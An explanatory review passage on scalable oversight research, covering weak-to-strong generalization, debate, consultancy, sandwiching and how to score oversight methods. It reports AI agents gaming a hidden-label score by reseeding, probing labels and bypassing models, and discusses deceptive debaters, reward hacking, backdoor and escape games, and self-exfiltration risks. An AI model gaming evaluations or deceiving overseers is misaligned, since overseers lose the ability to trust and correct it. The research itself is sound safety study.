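The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones. If they had used the story about Syme, the small model might have given (D) a 70% probability of being correct, although the correct answer is (B), that Syme was after a reward. They would then have trained the large model on that 70%, without giving it the official answer.

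Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 72% after training on its labels, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.4, so training on the flawed labels produced 40% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse. Kenton and colleagues used the same formula, with plain RLAIF as the low baseline, to calculate the 45% they reported for debate training.

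Chance has a large effect on the PGR when the gap is narrow. If the small model scores 80% and the ceiling is 82%, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the PGR by 0.5.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
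|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the responses, without the preferences |

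The strong students nearly always beat their weak supervisors, even though their training rewarded them for copying the supervisors' labels. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model with no extra training.

In chess, adding models of intermediate size between the weak and strong ones helped. The small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest. The same procedure brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on predicting human preferences.

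The poor result on human preferences is the most important of the three, because developers train the reward models used in RLHF on human preferences. Extra training on the text of the responses raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. The PGR reached 30% to 40% only when the researchers also used correct labels to decide when to stop training, which they described as cheating. They concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

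They also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and didn't use them to train anything, so even a PGR of 1 on this task wouldn't rule out reward hacking.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain training penalises the strong model whenever it departs from a weak label, including when the label is wrong. The confidence loss also rewards the student for sticking to its own opinion:

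loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, own verdict)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. The student's own verdict is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The formula is equivalent to training on a blended label:

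(1 − α) × weak label + α × own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives (D) a 70% chance of being correct and a large student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. The weak label alone would have pulled the student up to 70%, but the blended label is close to the student's original 20%.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss can also reinforce a student's mistakes. If the student had given (D) an 80% chance, its prediction would have rounded to 1 and the blended label would have been 0.925, further from the truth than the supervisor's label. This may be why the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, whose predictions were less reliable.

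The method also requires a rough estimate of what fraction of answers are correct. The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to make half of each batch round up. Related confidence losses did badly when one label was much more common than the other. A developer looking for rare security holes in a large program would have this imbalance, and might not know how rare the holes are.

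### Why a student can beat its teacher

One explanation is that the strong model already has the concept. For example, a model that has learned to continue stories well may represent why characters do things. The labels then only have to indicate which of its many concepts the supervisor wants, and imperfect labels may be good enough for that.

Burns and colleagues found some support for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activity. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 78% when the whole model was first trained on weak labels and the probes were then trained on correct labels as before. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though many of those labels were wrong.

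The other explanation is that the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. Suppose 70% of the labels are right. If the mistakes are random, nothing about a question predicts whether its label is wrong, so giving the correct answer every time is still the rule that fits the labels best. With enough data, a student could learn that rule and score close to 100%. But if the supervisor is wrong about every question on characters' motives and right about everything else, the rule that fits best includes those mistakes, and a student that learns it scores 70%.

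On science questions, the student became much more accurate than its labels when the researchers flipped them at random, but it improved very little when they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce it exactly. Results with real small models as supervisors fell between these extremes. Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

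Making the weak supervisor's mistakes trivial to copy removed almost all of the strong model's gain over the supervisor. The researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

Students also copy their supervisor more as training continues. When the supervisor was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned its mistakes, sometimes before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on language tasks compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

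### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues named two important ways their experiments differ from human supervision of a superhuman model. Both could make the results look too good.

The first is that people may be much easier to imitate than small language models. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. The students in these experiments had no such practice with small models. A superhuman model could learn to give whatever answer a hurried reader would give about Syme, mistakes included. The experiment with the added sentence, though an extreme case, suggests how badly that could go.

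They called the second "pretraining leakage". The strong models' pretraining data probably included people discussing many of these tasks, or similar ones, and doing them well. It can't include people demonstrating abilities that no person has. A model might acquire such abilities in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning, and they might be harder to bring out with labels.

A small experiment with images addressed the leakage problem. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised two student models that had learned from images without labels.

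| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so the effect doesn't require a student already trained on good examples of the task. The table also shows that PGR is a poor guide to which model to use. ViT-B/8 was more accurate but had the lower PGR because it had more room to improve.

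### What later theory explains

Most of the theoretical work since 2023 studies networks far simpler than language models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that the strong model outperforms the weak one when it can't fit the weak one's mistakes, and that the gain is related to how much the two disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends one of these results, proving that under certain assumptions the gain is at least the amount of disagreement. Its bounds for classification are less encouraging. They show that the strong model's error depends on how accurate the weak model is and how reliable its stated confidence is, and that too much training on the weak model's labels makes the strong model worse.

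Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks in which the stronger model (the student) is simply wider than the weaker one (the teacher). In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. For other targets and training times, they found smaller improvements or none.

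The student's improvement also depends on the source of the teacher's error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides this error into variance, which comes from the particular examples the teacher was trained on, and bias, which would remain on average over many such samples. When variance dominates, the student can always improve faster than its teacher as the amount of data grows. The student can remove bias only under further conditions.

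Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the idea that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. In their model, pre-training has narrowed a concept down to a small space of *s* dimensions without identifying it. The strong network then learns the concept from weak labels, and the number of examples it needs grows as *s*^1.5, however many dimensions the full input has. For *s* = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The network also keeps its other abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can erase related ones. But the proof only guarantees that the strong network locates the concept about as precisely as the weak one had, so it does less to explain why the strong network should surpass the weak one.

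A student can also outperform its teacher without any hidden knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes students that do so with the same capacity as their teachers, because they have too few examples to copy the teacher completely. Some of the student's knowledge may also come from the teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) seeks to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% teacher and reach 75%, by looking at what each model knows that the other doesn't. The small models used as teachers in these experiments had trained on correct labels for the task, so they had knowledge to pass on. A positive PGR is therefore weak evidence that the student already had the answers.

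Systematic errors are the main obstacle in theory, as they were in the experiments. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. It proposes a procedure with better guarantees but describes it as impractical. The student may still correct some errors. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the two models' internal representations to find what only the strong one can learn. The more a task depends on this, the further a student trained on weak labels falls short of its potential.

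*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that filtering out wrong labels on mathematics problems lowered the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then generalised poorly to hard ones. A two-stage method that improves both the labels and the questions raised the PGR, to as much as 100% for some models.

### Unfamiliar data and misleading concepts

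In the original experiments, the small model labelled the same kind of data it had trained on, but a person supervising a superhuman model would often have to judge things unlike anything they had seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

In one experiment, weak models trained on ordinary photographs labelled distorted ones, and a strong model was trained on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, the strong model ended up less accurate than its weak supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that labels which are both confident and wrong are especially harmful in these conditions, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

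Jeon and colleagues had some success with a similar idea, a method called RAVEN that uses several weak models and adjusts each one's weight while the strong model is training. It improved on the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task, and usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, with no indication of which one that was. But it begins by training only on examples where all the weak models agree, so the strong model starts by learning any mistakes they share.

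Correct labels don't solve the problem if they cover only easy cases. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved at puzzles overall, but not on the hardest ones, where they sometimes became slightly worse. Human supervisors who label only what they are sure of could run into the same problem.

The strong model may also learn the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested two related approaches, one that uses no labels and one that uses correct labels for easy examples only. Every method did significantly worse when another feature, such as what people believe or a text's political leaning, stood out more than truth. They also did worse when one label was much more common than the other. These methods don't train on weak labels, but they rely on the same assumption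 that truth is the most natural concept for a model to learn.

Jin and colleagues cite a study of a more worrying failure, in which strong models behaved well on subjects their weak supervisor knew about but remained misaligned on others. A supervisor who checked only familiar subjects would wrongly conclude that training had worked.

### Nine AI agents on the problem

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, much like the task that had the worst results in 2023.

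Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, sharing code and findings through a forum, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, this took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents could use a wider range of methods than plain training on weak labels, and many of their ideas drew on the strong model's own predictions. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the weak model was to be wrong about each kind of example. It combined that estimate with the strong model's predictions from before training to produce better labels, trained on them, and repeated the process. Another method, which reached 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of similar examples.

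The 0.97 measures how well agents can improve a method when something else supplies the score. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR, which depends on those labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test set. Developers supervising a model that nobody can check would have no such score. They could only apply a method found on other tasks and hope it transferred.

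The agents also took shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. Some retrained repeatedly with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden label. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both models. When the researchers limited the number of submissions, the agents budgeted them more carefully and kept using the same tricks unless the limit was extremely low.

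Tests on other data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers took two ideas from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's untrained judgments were much less reliable.

They also applied the method with the 0.78 score to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The model's untrained preferences between responses were too slight to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they only had the model choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

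## Attempts to compare the methods on one scale

The AI agents could improve weak-to-strong training quickly because they had a single metric to raise, the PGR. Scalable oversight as a whole has no such metric. Most of the researchers who have looked for one work on debate, so they usually compare debate with simpler ways of using a judge and rarely with the other four programmes.

### Debate on nine sets of questions

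*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad comparison. Previous tests of model debaters had relied mainly on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The 2024 study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with a text that only the debaters could see. Five hid nothing from the judge and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, which couldn't judge the image task.

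Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task. It did not reliably beat a judge who answered alone.

| Type of task | Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better |
| Hidden text | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Nothing hidden | GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Nothing hidden | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Difference could be chance |
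| Nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |
| Nothing hidden | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Images | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Difference could be chance |

On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when the researchers simply let it read the text.

Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because they had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They thought strong evidence for debate would be either a clear win over direct answering or a debate judge that did as well as a judge with access to the text, and they found neither. They remained optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and some training as a judge might help.

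The researchers also looked separately at sessions in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% with nothing hidden and 71% with images. In these sessions, judges were about as accurate with consultancy as with debate, or more accurate. But when the consultant was wrong, the judge usually went along with it. Judges of debates caught many more of the mistakes, though they also rejected more correct answers. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether all verdicts count equally or those on wrong answers count more.

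### What debate should have to beat

Researchers still disagree about the right baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that when debate beats consultancy with assigned sides, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They also distrust open consultancy, where the model picks its own side, because the result depends on how truthful current models are.

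Elasky and colleagues prefer to compare debate with open consultancy, because any advantage for debate should then come from the critic. They write in their blog post that Zachary Kenton suggested letting the critic agree with the answer to make the comparison as fair as possible.

Consultancy is also worth testing further for practical reasons because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in that situation. Ordinary use is closer to open consultancy, since a chatbot normally chooses what to argue for.

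Direct answering is also a weak baseline when the judge can't see the text, since debate can beat it just by passing on a few quotations. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the problem is more general, because it isn't obvious how to adjust for the extra information or intelligence that a stronger model brings to the judge.

### A score for what honesty earns

To avoid these problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark around a different measure. They illustrate the flaw in judge accuracy with a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer the model picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the right side on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so an OpenTrust judge would have been right equally often. A weak judge who examined the arguments would probably have done worse, even though OpenTrust involves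 no oversight. If the model began to defend wrong answers, the OpenTrust judge would accept those as well, and the model would receive full reward for them in training.

Their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), is how much more a model earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Suppose the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it defends. The researchers run the method twice on each question. In the Syme case, the model would defend the correct answer (B) in one run and the wrong answer (D) in the other:

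- Defending (B) earns log p_true, where p_true is the probability the judge gives (B) after that run.
- Defending (D) earns log p_false, where p_false is the probability the judge gives (D) after the other run.

The difference between the two rewards is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

If the judge gives (B) 0.8 in the first run and (D) 0.6 in the second, then

ASD = log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29

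The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. This judge sides with whichever answer it hears argued, so it would be right only half the time if researchers assigned the sides evenly. But it gives that answer a slightly higher probability when the answer is true, so an agent still scores slightly better by arguing honestly. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, and the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

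A judge who ignores the model has the same beliefs in both runs, so p_false is 1 − p_true. If that judge assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.8, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. The same relation holds when two identical debaters speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript in both runs. For that form of debate, ASD therefore contains the same information as a score for the judge. The two measures differ for methods in which the judge hears only one side.

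Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented the benchmark with a small demonstration at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. Three stronger models argued, and two of them were tested both with and without a calculator. A logarithmic score becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability, so the published results use a squared-error score instead. With this score, the ASD simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false) and ranges from −2 to 2.

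| Method | ASD (squared-error version) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument and no questions, a simplified form of RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate does modestly better than the judge alone. A score of 1.24 means the unaided judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%, and the best version of debate raised this to about 86%.

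The low scores for consultancy are more striking, because consultancy differs from the simplified RLHF mainly in letting the judge ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the exchange gives the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. The questions may not explain the whole drop, however, because the instructions also differed. Consultants had the "sole goal" of convincing the judge, while the models in the RLHF condition received the debaters' prompt, which included the statement that they had an opponent.

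The ASD also depends on how well models lie when told to. If a model argues weakly for the false answer, p_false falls and the method looks better than it is. Because an average can hide rare disasters, the researchers suggest also measuring the worst ASD that a method produces. One piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough for an AI system to steal its own weights.

The benchmark is intended for any scalable oversight method, and its released software lets others add more. But of the five programmes, the paper's experiments include only debate, and the ASD would fit weak-to-strong generalization poorly. In that method the supervisor labels each question without hearing from the strong model, so the ASD would be the same as for a judge working alone. It would not measure whether the strong model, once trained on those labels, outperforms them, which is the purpose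 of the method.

### Rating overseers like chess players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and three co-authors at MIT tried a scale that doesn't depend on a particular type of question. They had AI models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Each model received a rating for each role in each game, calculated from matches between every pair of models. The ratings work like the ones Khan and colleagues gave their debaters. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

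In the first of the four games, Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the second, debate, a judge has to pick the right side. In the third, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the code. In the fourth, a simulated crisis, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. In most of the debate tests, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In the backdoor tests, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked.

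They used these trends to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, where each model that passes oversight becomes the overseer of a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between the two lowers this to 6%, because each of the two steps succeeds only 24% of the time. If the game favours overseers by 400 points, adding the halfway model raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%, because each step then succeeds 76% of the time.

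In the real games, the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

Elasky and colleagues correctly cite this result as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the four games. However, a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate levels off at about 50% as the gap grows, so at 400 points debate was hardly better than guessing, and the comparison with Mafia is weak evidence of which method is better.

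The games also leave out most of what a developer would need to know. The researchers prompted models to act as adversaries and assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate to fool the judge. They multiplied results from single steps instead of running a chain of overseers, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. No people acted as overseers, and no model was trained on an overseer's verdicts. Debate was again the only one of the five programmes on the scale. The other three games are different situations in which oversight might fail, so the ratings compare tasks more than methods.

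### Three measures in one year

The main debate experiments of 2026 did not adopt the ASD or these ratings. Carro and colleagues cite Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues only for the idea of giving one side a tool such as a calculator, and measure how much judges' accuracy changes from that of their first answers. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of a judge's scores on correct and incorrect answers. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. They treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

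MCC, like macro-F1, penalises a judge who approves everything. Measuring change from the judge's first answer separates what the judge learned from what the judge already knew, without requiring a second group of participants.

But the measures can disagree. Imagine three judges who each evaluate 100 answers, of which 74 are correct:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
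| Approves everything | 74% | 0.43 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| Approves 74% of answers at random | 62% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves 70 of the correct answers and 13 of the wrong ones | 83% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Youden's J is the share of correct answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. The first two judges have no information about any answer, and they score zero on both MCC and Youden's J. The first judge scores higher on accuracy, but the second scores 7 points higher on macro-F1, a gap as large as the smallest gain that Elasky and colleagues reported for debate.

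Their results were open to this objection, because a critic could make the judge approve fewer answers. Replying to a reader, they acknowledged the problem in their draft and said they would correct it. They recalculated the results with random judges for comparison, and again with Youden's J. Debate still did better, so the gain was probably real, but the exchange shows that even specialists hadn't settled how to score a judge.

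Using the same measure wouldn't be enough anyway, because debate experiments also differ in their rules, tasks and judges.

### Where the 45% comes from

One result from 2026 does use a measure from another programme. Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training had a PGR of 45%, which follows from the best accuracy of each training method on held-out problems:

- RLAIF without a critic reached 72.63%.
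- Debate reached 74.74%.
- Training on the correct answers reached 77.30%.

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, the low baseline was the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Here it is a strong model that has already trained on the weak judge's verdicts. The judge solved 66.70% of the held-out problems by itself, and with that as the baseline, the result changes a good deal:

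PGR = (74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 8.04 / 10.60 ≈ 0.76

On the same basis, RLAIF without a critic would have a PGR of 0.56. The published 45% is a sensible measure of what the critic added, but it isn't comparable with the PGRs Burns and colleagues reported in 2023.

The PGR of 45% is also imprecise, because the gap is narrow. If debate's best accuracy were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the PGR would fall to 23%.

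### Two programmes on the same questions

A few studies have combined two of the methods in one experiment. In the most common design, a weak model labels questions with and without the help of a debate, and researchers then train a strong model on each set of labels.

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, did this with SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The weak model had 1.8 billion parameters and the strong one 7 billion. The researchers also tried a simpler kind of help, in which the strong model wrote background notes for the weak one.

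| How the weak model produced its labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the strong model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| With background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| After three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

The notes helped, but debate made no useful difference. In one example, the weak model correctly rejected the claim that organic chemistry is the study of hydrogen, but accepted it after reading a debate. Sang and colleagues suspected that the long transcripts had confused such a small model. The debaters had also not been trained to follow instructions, so they may have argued badly.

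A year later, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a stronger weak model, which had 7 billion parameters to the strong model's 14 billion. Lang and colleagues also trained their weak model on debate transcripts together with the correct answers, whereas Sang and colleagues had only shown theirs the transcripts.

| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels made with debate | Ceiling | PGR without → with debate |
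|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

Debate improved all four results, but the large changes in PGR come from gains of about one percentage point or less. The last row, AnthropicHH, is the least convincing. It is a set of human preferences that the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. Even the model trained on correct labels barely did better than that, so there was almost no gap to recover and a PGR of 70% means very little.

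Some of the improvement may also come from averaging. The debate method combined the labels of four weak models, each trained on different debates, while the ordinary method used the labels of only one. Lang and colleagues found that these groups did better than groups whose members were all trained on the same debates, so variety in the debates seems to have helped.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a more controlled comparison using the word game Codenames. A small language model gives a clue, and a program guesses which words the clue refers to. The model's true score is the number of good words guessed before the first bad one. As in sandwiching, a flawed overseer supplies the reward and a flawless one checks the result. Both overseers are short programs, so the researchers could choose the flaw exactly.

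In one test, the overseer ignored two of the four bad words and the model had an extra incentive to fool it. The true score was 1.73 when the overseer had no help and 2.35 under what the researchers call consultancy, where the model had to list the words its clue was meant for. Adding a trained critic that could point out bad words raised the score to 2.87, and the researchers consider this set-up roughly equivalent to one round of debate. When the overseer instead saw all the bad words but underrated two of them, the critic added almost nothing to consultancy (2.40 compared with 2.38), because it could draw attention to a word but couldn't correct the overseer's judgment of it.

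These scores share a task, an overseer and a measure, so they are unusually easy to compare. They are less useful for predicting how people would do, because the rules of the game determined in advance which flaws each method could fix.

| Programme | Tested on the same task as | Same judge? | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Weak-to-strong generalization | Yes in Sang and colleagues, partly in Lang and colleagues | Yes, accuracy or PGR |
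| Weak-to-strong generalization | Debate | As above | As above |
| Sandwiching | Supplied the design for comparing consultancy with a near-equivalent of debate | Yes, simulated overseers | Yes, the true score in the word game |
| Recursive reward modelling | Apparently none, unless the word game's critic counts as a first step | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Apparently none | – | – |

Sandwiching is a way to test the other four methods, which leaves six pairs to compare. Only one pair, debate and weak-to-strong generalization, seems to have been tested directly. But the studies of that pair compared weak-to-strong training with and without debate, so they don't show which of the two a developer should choose. Jin and colleagues, who used a weak critic to guide a stronger model, leave combining this approach with debate to future work.

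The design used by Sang and colleagues could compare more of the methods in the table. One weak judge could label the same questions in four ways: alone, after a debate, with a critic's help, and by splitting each question into parts. Researchers could then take identical copies of a strong model, train one copy on each set of labels, and score them all against the same correct answers.

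## What each method assumes about judges and honest models

Researchers could train copies of one model on labels from several methods to learn which labels work best on questions with known answers. Whether a method would still work on questions nobody can answer depends on its assumptions about the judge and the model. The five programmes make quite different assumptions, partly because they are different kinds of thing.

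### Training methods, a test and a learning effect

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for training a model. Each specifies who evaluates or demonstrates the work and what help that person gets. Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing training methods. Weak-to-strong generalization is a learning effect, which Burns and colleagues call a "phenomenon", in which a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor. This doesn't always occur. Researchers also use the name for techniques that strengthen the effect, such as the confidence loss, and for experiments in which a small model takes the place of a human supervisor.

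A bad result therefore means something different for each method. If judges keep losing track of a debate, developers can change the rules. If non-experts fail in a sandwiching experiment, the experiment has worked, because it is meant to reveal such failures. If a student model copies its supervisor's mistakes, the weak-to-strong effect is too small on that task, and developers need better labels or another training method.

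In the table, what a model "wants" means what its training rewards, which may not be what the trained model actually aims for.

| Programme | What the judge must get right | What the method assumes the model wants and knows | What breaks if the model deceives | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The narrow dispute that the debaters end up with | Wants to win, and knows enough to find its opponent's flaws | Two debaters could cooperate to hide a flaw, or avoid some arguments during training | Questions with known answers on which both debaters defend the same falsehood |
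| Iterated amplification | How to split a question and combine the answers | Wants to match the team's answer, and knows enough to answer each part | One false part enters the combined answer, and the next model learns it | Separate copies that disagree about a part, or expert checks of random parts |
| Recursive reward modelling | The rating, with an assistant's help | Wants high ratings, and reports the flaws it knows about | The assistant hides flaws, and the next model learns to produce them | Planted flaws that the assistant fails to mention |
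| Sandwiching | When to trust the model (non-experts) and whether the result is good (experts) | Knows more than it shows, with no assumption about what it wants | The model behaves well on the tested subject and badly on others | The experts' check, but only on subjects they know |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Enough of the labels, without systematic errors that are easy to copy | Already knows the task, and learns the task more readily than the supervisor's mistakes | The model answers as the supervisor would, or behaves well only on familiar questions | Correct answers that the supervisor doesn't have |

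Debate is the only one of the five methods designed for models that will mislead the judge when doing so is rewarded. Amplification has no other model that is rewarded for exposing a false answer, and neither does recursive reward modelling with a single assistant.

Most of the checks in the last column need questions with known answers. If a model could recognise such questions, it could answer them honestly and deceive the judge on the rest.

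### The case for one research agenda

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which three colleagues helped draft, Ansh Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction. Both are ways to train a model on work that people have trouble evaluating. "Scalable oversight" here has its narrower meaning of making the judge stronger.

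Radhakrishnan gives two examples of hybrids. In one, a person asks the model to criticise two answers to the question about why Syme accepted the mission, then picks an answer and states how confident they are. The developer trains the reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with an extra term that encourages confident predictions. In the other, a person works with copies of a weak model, as in amplification, and a stronger model learns to imitate the team. The developer adds random noise to the team's answers in the hope that the stronger model will learn the task itself and not just how to simulate the team. Noise doesn't remove the team's systematic errors, so this works only if the task is easier to learn than the errors.

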